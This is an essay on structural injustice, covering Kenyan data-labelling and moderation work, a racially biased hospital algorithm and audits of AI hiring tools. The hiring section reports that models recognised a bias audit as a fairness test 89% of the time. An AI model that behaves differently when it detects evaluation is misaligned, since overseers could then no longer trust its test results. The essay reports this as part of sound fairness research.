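Young worried that blaming the powerful would let everyone else relax. She criticised the philosopher Thomas Pogge for writing that rich countries impose an unjust economic order on poor ones, since this implies that ordinary people have nothing to do. But she allowed that officials of the International Monetary Fund might deserve blame for harsh loan conditions with traceable effects on the poor. By the same reasoning, a brand could deserve blame for a buying policy with traceable effects on a factory. Some lawyers had already proposed making American clothing companies liable for their contractors' violations. Young's only reservation was that this strategy could not work across different countries' legal systems.

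### Avoidable and deliberate injustice

McKeown thinks Young's definition of structural injustice fails because it leaves out power. McKeown takes her own account of power from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg. A teacher's grades give her power over a student only because parents, universities and employers act on them. A landlord can threaten a tenant with eviction because courts and police will enforce it. This power depends on other people's cooperation, which they can withdraw. The weaker party can also form a rival group, such as a trade union. Young endorsed this view in her 1990 book, and McKeown is puzzled that she did not use it later.

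McKeown distinguishes three types of structural injustice:

| Type | Can people foresee it? | Can anyone remedy it? | Does anyone intend it? | Her example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | No | No | No | Climate change, arguably |
| Avoidable | Yes | Yes, but they fail to | Not necessarily | Housing deprivation |
| Deliberate | Yes | Yes, but they fail to | Yes, because they benefit | Sweatshops |

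She holds powerful agents morally responsible for avoidable and deliberate injustices, and doubts that any pure structural injustices exist. Even climate change fits the pure type poorly, because scientists have long foreseen the harm. The table also has no category for an injustice that everyone foresees but no existing agent can remedy, which is roughly how Young sees Sandy's housing market.

McKeown classes Sandy's case as avoidable, citing evidence from the sociologist Matthew Desmond. In American housing courts, 90% of landlords have lawyers, but only 10% of tenants do. A programme in the South Bronx that gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of cases. This shows that a government can keep many tenants in their homes at modest cost, but not that it can house everyone, because legal aid doesn't increase the supply of apartments. Desmond's larger proposal,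 housing vouchers for all low-income families, is more relevant to Sandy, who needs help with the cost of a new home.

McKeown considers sweatshops deliberate because multinational brands work to keep labour cheap by lobbying governments, setting their own industry standards, adopting weak codes of conduct and manipulating consumers. She considers the objection that nobody fully controls the outcome of such efforts, and answers that trying to perpetuate an injustice can deserve blame even when other people's actions make the attempt fail.

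It is harder to show that a brand intends the workers to be vulnerable and doesn't just want low costs. One test is whether the brand would mind if the workers became secure and the shirts stayed just as cheap. A company that only wants cheap shirts wouldn't mind, and if it failed to help, the injustice would count as avoidable. The injustice is deliberate if the company needs the workers to be weak, as it does when it pays lobbyists to weaken unions.

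### Injustice that no one can trace

Browne takes almost the opposite approach in the same collection. Young often says that nobody can trace a structural injustice to particular agents, and Browne makes this its defining feature. On her stricter definition, human trafficking is not a structural injustice, even though poverty exposes people to it, because someone can identify the traffickers. In her example of a structural action, a woman rents a house in the London suburbs because she works in the centre. She adds to the demand for housing, but nobody could connect her lease to any particular person's homelessness.

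The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni challenges this with a thought experiment. Fifty million people each have a switch that turns on their lights and also sends a tiny current to a man in a torture machine. No single switch makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause him severe pain. Sangiovanni argues that people who know this and remain indifferent treat the man as an inferior. Browne replies that the wires make the connection traceable and that the group could agree to rewire their lights. Rosa has no known connection of this kind to trace and no obvious alternative to renting somewhere.

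The reply makes the boundary depend partly on what people can find out, and Browne accepts that it moves. Fifty years ago, she says, people could not have known that their ordinary conduct was changing the climate. Scientists then traced the connection, people began to expect one another to recycle plastics, and campaigners could press for legal bans on some uses. A structural injustice can thus become one for which someone is at fault. Browne adds that the reverse could happen if people hand over decisions to neural networks whose workings they can't follow. In *The Problem of Structural Injustice*, Browne (2025) points out that most thinking about technology governance still relies on liability, and asks who is responsible when nobody is liable.

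Browne's definition gives companies an incentive to keep their lists of suppliers secret. Secrecy makes a company's contribution to a harm harder to trace, and the company could then describe the harm as structural. Browne can answer that a hidden connection is still traceable, since an investigator only needs access to the records. But until someone opens those records, outsiders will often be unable to tell whether the harm is structural.

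### The laws behind Marcell's poverty

Mantouvalou looks for causes in statutes and court judgments. Sandy's story is too general to show which laws trapped her, so Mantouvalou turns to Marcell, a 26-year-old in England with a nine-year-old son. He left college to support his family and moved from London to Newcastle, where living was cheaper. In 2015 an agency employed him as a cleaner for fifteen hours a week at £6.70 an hour, which left him about £420 a month. He lived on noodles for five months to buy a carpet before his son visited.

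Marcell wanted to be a security guard, but the compulsory licence cost £220. The next year he worked twenty-two hours a week and earned about £500 a month. He said he had been better off working fifteen hours a week, because at that time he got help with his rent.

Marcell's story, like Sandy's, could have happened without anyone breaking the law. But Mantouvalou can name rules that made Marcell easy to exploit. British courts have held that a business that uses agency workers is usually not their employer. In a 2008 case, a woman had worked for one council through an agency for three years and lost her place when she fell ill. The court ruled that she had no claim against the council, though it acknowledged that agency workers had little protection. The Welfare Reform Act 2012 allows officials to cut the benefits of people who refuse work. Mantouvalou thinks this rule may have pushed Marcell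 into the agency job.

Mantouvalou calls such cases "state-mediated" structures of injustice, although the laws behind them have respectable aims, such as flexible work or getting people off benefits. One objection is that a few bad employers can abuse any law. She answers that she means only identifiable rules accompanied by widespread exploitation, and that the state knows or ought to know about the pattern. She looks to human rights law for a way to make governments change such rules.

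### What the disagreement is about

McKeown and Mantouvalou largely agree. Mantouvalou treats the state as one of McKeown's powerful agents but cares less about its intentions, because a harmful law can trap people whether or not anyone meant it to. McKeown could reply that intentions matter for reform. If employers lobbied for the rules on agency work because they wanted workers with fewer rights, they will probably resist a new law or find a way around it.

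Browne acknowledges that her view conflicts with McKeown's and Mantouvalou's. She would say that a brand's lobbying and a government's statute are traceable, so the harm they do is a matter of liability. McKeown could answer that Browne's definition then covers almost nothing and draws attention away from the agents who could do the most. Mantouvalou could add that a law is easy to trace even when the thousands of employers who benefit from it are not.

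The three disagree partly about a word, since they all want to hold culpable agents to account. In practice, they differ in what they would investigate first. McKeown would ask who has the power to end the injustice, Mantouvalou which rules make people vulnerable, and Browne whether anyone can trace the harm at all. Browne's category is still useful because an injustice may remain even after a brand is punished and a statute is reformed. AI companies' supply chains are a good test because they involve a few very large buyers, many contractors and workers with little protection.

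### The AI labour supply chain

Data workers label, rate or moderate data for AI systems. SOMO, a Dutch centre that studies multinational companies, reports that these workers also increasingly test finished chatbots for false or dangerous answers. A developer such as OpenAI or Meta decides what work it needs and buys it from a contractor, which hires staff or offers tasks on an online platform. According to SOMO, almost 500 companies collect and label data for AI.

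Sama, a San Francisco company with a large operation in Nairobi, has worked for both Meta and OpenAI. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reported that Sama did most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, and called such workplaces "digital sweatshops". According to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), data workers without professional safeguards also labelled violent material and depictions of child abuse to train ChatGPT. Such labels teach a system to recognise material it should not produce.

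Pay varies with the task and the country. *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* (2025), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, reports pay as low as $2 an hour for people who look at graphic images for eight to twelve hours a day. A researcher writing for ADM+S, an Australian research centre, interviewed people who mostly did simpler tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in pictures. They normally received A$6 a day or less. They had no formal contracts, and the platforms classed them as "users" instead of employees.

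The contractor Scale AI told AFP (2025) that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Both accounts can be true, because the minimum wage is low in many of these countries and a fair hourly rate isn't enough to live on if the platform offers only two hours of tasks a day. Fairwork, an Oxford project, provides more systematic evidence from a survey of over 700 platform workers. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that none of the 15 platforms Fairwork assessed did better than the "bare minimum" on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation.

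Brookings also cites a 2025 survey by the human rights organisation Equidem, in which 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya reported 60 incidents of psychological harm, including panic attacks, post-traumatic stress disorder and substance dependence. One worker may have reported several incidents, and people who have suffered may be more willing to talk, so we can't infer from these numbers how common the harm is. Equidem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, based on 116 workers, attributes the harm to the power of the companies at the top of the chain, informal employment and pressure to meet targets. According to testimony in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*, workers could lose money for missing targets even when the material was hard to judge.

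Scale AI says it always warns people about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and provides mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. Meta has said it requires its contractors to provide counselling and pay above the local industry standard.

### Lawsuits and unions in Kenya

Former moderators in Kenya are suing Meta and Sama. One alleges that job advertisements hid the nature of the work from recruits from other African countries, and that Sama fired the moderator for trying to form a union. According to Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content*, settlement talks broke down in late 2023, and the court postponed a ruling expected in February 2026 without setting a new date. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports on a claim that averages 120 million shillings per person.

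Meta argued that it had never employed the moderators and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but in 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the cases to proceed. Young thought that liability for contractors' violations could not cross borders, but workers may be able to avoid this problem by suing the foreign company in their own country. They would still have to prove their case and collect any damages.

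Sama may not survive to pay its share. *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (Capital FM, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the company announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta that it said it had tried to keep. In November, Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that Sama was winding down. Sama blames the lawsuits, but losing the contract presumably hurt it too.

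Kenyan data workers have formed the African Content Moderators Union and the Data Labelers Association, which seek fair pay, clear contracts and psychological support. In McKeown's terms, these are rival alliances against the companies. Members risk losing work by joining, since a client can move its work elsewhere, as Meta did when it left Sama.

### Avoidable or deliberate

Sharma's thesis, *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism* (2025), applies Young's and McKeown's ideas to the AI supply chain. Sharma classes the exploitation of data workers as deliberate and the harm from mining minerals for AI as avoidable. Sharma finds that power is concentrated in the multinational companies that use the labour and materials, and holds them morally responsible for both harms.

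There is strong evidence that the harm to data workers is at least avoidable. Scale AI can warn people about disturbing tasks only because it foresees them. A developer can require shorter shifts, counselling and a minimum rate in its contracts, and pay the contractor enough to provide them. Sama's redundancies show how much a contractor can depend on one client. Like a small factory, a small contractor that raised its prices alone might lose the work, but Meta and OpenAI can't use that excuse for what they pay their suppliers.

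To call the injustice deliberate, we need evidence that a company wants its workers to remain weak. Low pay is not enough, since the company may care only about price. Non-disclosure agreements are more suspicious because they discourage workers from comparing conditions or complaining in public. Companies can say they need secrecy to protect private data, but ADM+S points out that the data sets are already anonymised. Retaliation against a union would be even clearer evidence. Fairwork reported "trade union victimisation" at Sama, although it also acknowledged that managers had engaged with its findings and promised improvements.

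This evidence mostly concerns the contractor. If the Kenyan court finds that Sama fired a moderator for organising, the term "deliberate" will apply to Sama. It would also apply to Meta or OpenAI if, for example, internal messages showed that they chose contractors for their ability to keep unions out. Without such evidence, Sharma's verdict on the developers goes beyond what is publicly known. Their failure is better described as avoidable, and on McKeown's account they are still morally responsible for it.

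Browne would see the lawsuits as an attempt to turn part of a structural injustice into a fault-based one. Even if the lawsuits succeeded completely, hundreds of other companies would still compete on price, and many people would still need work badly enough to accept the conditions. Nobody can trace that competition and need to a particular developer, so they would remain structural in her sense.

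Mantouvalou's approach again directs attention to the law. Meta's claim that it was not the moderators' employer resembles the British ruling about the council and its agency worker, and a statute that made clients share an employer's duties would address both. The full name of the local company in the lawsuit is Samasource Kenya EPZ. "EPZ" stands for "export processing zone", the arrangement that Young described in the clothing trade. The government also has a reason not to offend foreign clients. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's wish for outsourcing jobs has led it, in effect, to side with Meta in a separate case. That is a commentator's view of a different dispute, so it supports a suspicion about labour law more than a conclusion.

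### How data work differs from a sweatshop

Only one company stood between Meta and the Facebook moderators in Nairobi, and the moderators knew whose rules they were applying. This makes it easier to hold Meta responsible than a clothing brand, which may have thousands of suppliers and some of its sewing done in private homes. Platform work is harder to trace, because someone who draws boxes around cars in pictures may not know which developer requested the work.

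The source of the harm also differs, because some of a moderator's harm comes from the work itself. A factory can make the same shirt with fire exits and an eight-hour day. A moderator with a good salary and a counsellor still has to watch the video of a murder, and if nobody does, users may see it. Better conditions can reduce this harm but not remove it, so "avoidable" applies to only part of it. Software could take over more of the viewing, but then many moderators would lose their jobs.

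Chatbot customers also have less information than clothing customers. Someone who dislikes how a clothing brand treats its workers can check the label and buy a different brand. A chatbot has no label naming the people who trained it, and its rivals may use the same contractors. Large customers are in a better position to find out. American students once got their universities to ask where sweatshirts came from, and a university that buys chatbot licences could ask the developer which contractors it uses, what they pay and whether their workers may join a union.

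## How AI systems reproduce structural injustice

A university that asks a developer about its contractors will learn how the company treats some of the people who build its systems. It will learn less about how those systems affect patients and job applicants, who usually neither work for the developer nor buy from it. Hospitals and employers buy the systems and use them to make decisions about these people. The best-documented case of harm comes from American hospitals, and nobody involved seems to have intended it.

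### The hospital algorithm

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools, using an academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients.

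The developer wanted to predict which patients would need a lot of care. It chose each patient's total medical spending in the coming year as the target, and predicted it from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The scores predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But the scores used spending as a proxy for medical need, and Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

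The scores were misleading because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poor patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, even if they are insured. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. In one trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was also Black.

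Himmelreich and Lim add that in many parts of the country, White patients live closer to medical services. They doubt that the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades, directly caused the mistrust, because too few Black Americans know about it. Nobody has worked out how much each of these causes contributes to the $1,801.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the effect on the programme. They kept replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

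Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the software selected and would have made up more than 46% in the simulation, as PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* correctly reported. Himmelreich and Lim mistakenly write that more than 46% of Black patients should have received help and only 17.7% did. Black patients were about 12% of the sample and the cut-off admitted the top 3%, so the software selected roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. In the simulation it would have selected nearly 12% of Black patients. An auditor who compared selection rates would therefore have seen no disadvantage for Black patients, and one who checked the spending forecasts would have found them well calibrated. Finding the problem required comparing the scores with patients' health.

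The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target:

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all spending | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

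Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of patients who were Black, and made the model only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The share was still far below the simulation's 46.5%, presumably because the simulation sorted patients by how ill they turned out to be, which cannot be known in advance.

The manufacturer ran a separate test on its own data about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with spending reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

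Human review had raised the share of Black patients in the programme much less. Doctors made the final decisions on most patients, and 19.2% of those who joined were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random from patients with similar scores.

The developer's choice to predict spending was reasonable. Insurers record spending carefully, the programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted spending. But the developer could change the target once it knew the effects, so this part of the injustice was avoidable in McKeown's terms. The lower spending on Black patients has many more causes, most of them beyond a software company's control.

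### From the choice of problem to the clinic

A poor choice of target is one of the ways an existing inequality can enter a system. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, define AI bias as a form of structural injustice that exists when AI systems combine with other social factors to make inequalities worse. They divide the development of medical AI into four stages: choosing a problem, preparing the data, building and testing the model, and using it. Their example is software that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease.

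A team might choose this disease because people with diabetes should have their eyes checked every year, which produces plenty of photographs. That is sensible, but some illnesses have far more funding and data than others. Lin and Chen report that cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects White Americans, gets 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black Americans. If teams work where there is funding and data, they will tend to build tools for people who already get more medical attention. Himmelreich and Lim point out that AI research is also very expensive, so powerful companies typically decide which problems it addresses.

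Next, the team collects photographs from hospitals that store them digitally. Most of the medical data used to train AI in the United States has come from California, Massachusetts and New York. One of the largest collections of skin-cancer images contains a disproportionate number from light-skinned people, and Lin and Chen say such collections produce systems that work less well on darker skin.

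Someone must also supply labels, the answers that the model learns to reproduce. Eye specialists can grade each photograph, but they may be less accurate with kinds of patients they rarely see. Labels taken from doctors' notes may reflect the doctors' prejudices.

The team then tests the model on photographs it has set aside. If these come from the same hospitals, a good result shows only how the model will do with similar patients. The team also has to decide what information to use. Lin and Chen describe a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. It included race because researchers had found that race correlated with success, and it gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances. Nobody knows why the correlation exists, but these women may have received worse care. If so, a doctor who relies on the calculator might steer Black and Hispanic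 women towards another caesarean because of how hospitals treated earlier patients. Leaving race out doesn't guarantee fairness either, as the hospital software shows.

Once the eye software is on sale, a rich hospital can use it as a second opinion, while a poor one may have to rely on it alone. Lin and Chen worry that this will widen the gap in care. However, if the poor hospital has no eye specialist, its patients may be better off with mediocre software than with no examination.

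The way people use a system can put one group at a disadvantage even when its error rate is the same for everyone. Himmelreich and Lim give the example of police who install number-plate readers along main roads where Black Americans are more likely to live. The readers may be equally likely to misread any plate, but Black drivers will pass them more often and so face more false matches with the list of wanted cars.

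Small differences between groups can compound over several steps. Suppose the eye software helps a patient only if her clinic has bought it, she gets an appointment, the model detects her disease and someone arranges treatment. If each step succeeds 90% of the time for one group and 80% for another, 66% of the first group would get treatment but only 41% of the second. That is a gap of 25 percentage points, but an auditor who examined only one step would find a gap of 10.

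Himmelreich and Lim apply similar reasoning to the course of a person's life. The hospital software may do little harm by itself, since some patients can argue their case or find other treatment. But a patient who misses preventive care may become sicker, which leads to further disadvantages. This accumulation of harm is plausible, though neither they nor Lin and Chen measure the total effect. Some steps in the sequence may also offset others, for example if a clinic gives extra help to patients who often miss appointments.

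### Testing hiring tools with names

In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental résumé screener trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The case is a clear example of a model reproducing inequality in its training data, but it is a poor guide to the language models that employers use today.

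Researchers have tested language models in hiring with a method first used on human employers, sending identical résumés under different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to invite applicants for a phone interview. They used 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States, and in each pair one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large American companies.

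None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. After correction for the number of tests, seven favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, but ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap in either test. Gao and colleagues think developers' later training explains the change, but they did not test this.

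Two more experiments from 2026 found little or no effect of names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical triage to five current models. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. When the models rated applicants one at a time, Black names had a small advantage of about 0.05 points, which was below the threshold. Applicants listed first in a group of four gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race or gender on the rankings.

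In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job. They found little or no bias by race or ethnicity, or against Indian surnames associated with particular castes. When they showed the models two résumés at a time, the order of the résumés again affected which one the models chose.

Other results conflict with these. According to Roy and colleagues, a large 2025 experiment by An and colleagues found that several models gave higher scores to women's names but lower scores to Black men's names when qualifications were comparable. An auditor who compared only men with women would have missed the lower scores for Black men.

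*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models that anyone can download, which varied the wording of the job advertisement. Wording that stressed qualities such as assertiveness lowered women's scores, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every difference goes the same way. What the researchers call coded-exclusion language lowered non-White candidates' scores much more, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76.

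The disagreement may come partly from how the tests indicated the applicant's race or gender. In the advertisement tests, the researchers stated it outright, and by varying this label they found that it was the main cause of the effect. Real résumés rarely include such a label. Names are a weaker signal, and a model may react differently to a club membership or a women's college.

The models can also often recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave them one résumé under four names. The models ranked all four applicants equally and, when later asked what the request was for, described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on lists in which the applicants' qualifications differed as well as their names. For those lists, the models mentioned fairness only 2% of the time.

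On the evidence so far, a current model is probably less likely than a human recruiter to reject a résumé because of a Black name. But a model that favours women by several points treats equally qualified men unfairly. Employers also can't rely on human reviewers to correct a biased model. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions.

All these name tests check for discrimination between applicants who are identical except for their names. They would miss a structural injustice, which would mostly affect what is on the résumé, such as the career breaks of the women who applied for programming jobs.

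### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. All the employers used software from one company, pymetrics, which has applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current workers from random people in its database. The models recommended 58% of applicants per job on average, and employers usually rejected the rest without further consideration.

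Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants. The first rate is 90% of the second, which passes the usual American test for hiring. Under that test, regulators may investigate if one group's rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the difference is significant.

But the test applies to each job separately, and averaging over all jobs had hidden many failures. After correction for the number of tests, about 11% of the positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. In computing and mathematical jobs, 15 of 48 positions failed before the correction and eight failed after it.

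Pymetrics had tried to remove such gaps from every model, and the games contained no names, schools or other obvious signs of race. Bommasani and colleagues did not establish why the gaps remained, but the models may have learned them from the existing workforce. An employer makes an ordinary decision when it chooses 50 good workers as examples, but if past hiring was unequal, the model may favour applicants who play the games the way those workers do. However, game scores also differ for other reasons, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance.

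### One model for many employers

An applicant whom one employer treats badly can usually apply to another, but this is less likely to help if both use the same software. Of the models in the pymetrics data, 42 served more than one company. Applicants' results from the games also stayed on file for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect many applications. Among people who applied for ten jobs, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that an applicant would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected from every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

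Bommasani and colleagues calculated how every applicant would have done at every job, and found that each would have been recommended by at least one model. The people whom the software rejected everywhere they applied had applied to the wrong places, and probably had no way to know it, though some may also have been weaker candidates.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, however the employers rank them. If the employers share a ranking, a candidate the first employer narrowly rejects becomes the second employer's best remaining choice. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether or not the employers share a ranking. They add that one shared algorithm might make discrimination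 easier to find and correct.

As with Haslanger's example of the single A, the number of jobs determines how many people go without one, and the algorithm affects only who they are. But Young cares whether the same people lose every time. Suppose the 100 people compete again each year for five years. If employers share one fixed ranking, the same ten will be unemployed the whole time. If the rankings are random and independent each year, any particular person has a one-in-100,000 chance of being unemployed for all five years. With the fixed ranking, ten people have lost almost any chance to use their abilities at work. Employers could avoid this by changing the algorithm regularly or by selecting some applicants at random.

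Himmelreich and Lim ask whether AI has become part of what Rawls called the basic structure, and leave the question open. They cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that it has, because technology increasingly shapes how institutions distribute rights and opportunities. They also note that Okin criticised Rawls for neglecting the family, so the list of institutions has been open to revision before. Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, treats the development and use of algorithms as a social institution in its own right. He thinks it is more opaque and efficient than older institutions and needs less human involvement.

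A hiring model that many employers use fits Young's idea of structure quite well. Like the roads that determine the length of Sandy's commute, it is the result of decisions people made earlier. It narrows the options of people in some social positions, and applicants have no say in how it works, which Young calls domination. A tool that only one company uses fits less well, because it is more like a single landlord's rule.

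Whether hiring software is already part of the structure therefore depends on how widely employers use the same products. Bommasani and colleagues report that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and that in 2023 more than 60 of the 100 largest companies used products from one firm, HireVue. But the 156 employers in the pymetrics data are a small part of the labour market. The models that Gao and colleagues tested also differed in whom they favoured and by how much, so employers using different models would not all reject the same people.

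### Whether diverse teams build fairer systems

Many people expect systems to be fairer if women and minorities help build them. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, write that the shortage of both in machine learning "directly contributes to the creation of unfair algorithms". Their example is software that fails to detect Black faces, probably because its developers trained it mostly on White ones. Himmelreich and Lim see a considerable risk that AI will perpetuate injustice to women if no women who notice such problems work on it. These expectations are reasonable, but neither work tests them.

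In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Bo Cowgill and colleagues tested whether biased predictions come from the engineers who build a model or the data used to train it. They asked about 400 AI engineers to build models that predicted people's performance in mathematics, and randomly varied the data, incentives and advice that the engineers received. The biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers, or engineers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test, wrote less biased code.

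They did find that averaging predictions from different demographic groups improved accuracy, because engineers from the same group tended to make similar errors. If one engineer's model predicts a score six points too high and another's predicts it four points too low, their average is only one point too high. If both are six points too high, averaging doesn't help. An employer that hires one woman for a team of men will not get this benefit unless her work affects the result.

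The experiment is good evidence against the idea that an engineer's identity makes code fairer, but its engineers all had the same task. Someone else had already decided what to predict, which was the most important decision in the hospital case. Lin and Chen think the make-up of a team affects which problems it works on, and they link the lack of research on women's health to the shortage of women in science. They mention a health-tracking app whose makers left out menstruation. A woman on that team might well have noticed the omission, but her colleagues would also have had to listen to her.

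### The case for better data

Someone could accept this evidence and still see the failures as ordinary engineering mistakes rather than structural injustice. The hospital software had the wrong target and the skin-cancer systems had too few images of dark skin, and on this view better data will fix both.

For the skin-cancer systems this is largely right, since more images of dark skin should make them more accurate for those patients. Obermeyer and colleagues also say that biases from a badly chosen target are "fixable", and the manufacturer's 84% reduction supports them. Balch criticises attempts to improve algorithms without changing who has power over them, calling them "largely unsuccessful". That description is too sweeping, given the manufacturer's result and the change in language models since 2023.

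Collecting more data on the same target would not have helped the hospital's patients. Even a model that predicted spending perfectly would give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient whose care cost more. The developer had to know that hospitals spend unequally to see the mistake. The structural account explains why such mistakes so often harm the same people. Errors that come from unequal care will mostly harm those who got less of it, whereas random errors would harm White patients about as often as Black ones.

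The improved target has a related weakness, because a hospital can count only the illnesses its doctors have diagnosed. Black patients in the study had more chronic conditions than White patients but fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9), so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses. If so, the hospital would have to improve these patients' care before it could collect better data about them.

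Accurate predictions also don't settle how people should use them. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) make this point about education in *Beyond "Fairness"*. Older American admissions tests included questions that assumed knowledge of polo and regattas. Test makers learned to compare groups' results and choose questions that met a standard of fairness, but Madaio and colleagues say they paid much less attention to how they defined ability. Similarly, a model might predict dropout equally well for every group of pupils. One school could use it to offer extra teaching to the pupils likely to drop out, while another could use it to move them into easier courses to improve the school's results.

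The hospital programme, too, could admit only a small share of patients, whatever target the developer chose. A better target would give more of those places to the patients who need them most. To end the difference in spending, the health system would also have to make care easier to reach and win the trust of Black patients who now avoid it.

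## Unequal access to technology jobs

Technology jobs usually pay well, and some of the people in them have a say over products that millions of others use. These are reasons to care who gets the jobs even if a mixed team doesn't write fairer code, as Cowgill's experiment with 400 engineers suggested it may not. The term "technology jobs" covers software, data, AI and related technical work in any industry, so it includes a programmer at a bank but not a receptionist at Google.

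### Who holds the jobs

The best American figures come from the government's monthly household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* is part of a set of tables with averages for 2025. Here they are beside the figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published for 2015:

| Share of jobs, 2015 → 2025 | Women | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
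|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer and mathematical jobs | 24.7% → 27.5% | 8.6% → 9.5% | 19.9% → 25.2% | 6.8% → 8.7% |
| Software developers | 17.9% → 20.3% | 5.0% → 5.4% | 33.8% → 39.8% | 5.4% → 6.1% |
| Systems analysts | 34.2% → 44.0% | 9.6% → 15.0% | 19.6% → 19.9% | 6.9% → 10.7% |
| Support specialists | 26.4% → 29.1% | 12.5% → 13.1% | 9.6% → 14.0% | 8.4% → 9.2% |
| Computer and information systems managers | 27.2% → 25.1% | 5.6% → 4.5% | 14.2% → 20.0% | 4.8% → 7.0% |
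| All workers (2025 only) | 47.1% | 12.7% | 7.5% | 20.0% |

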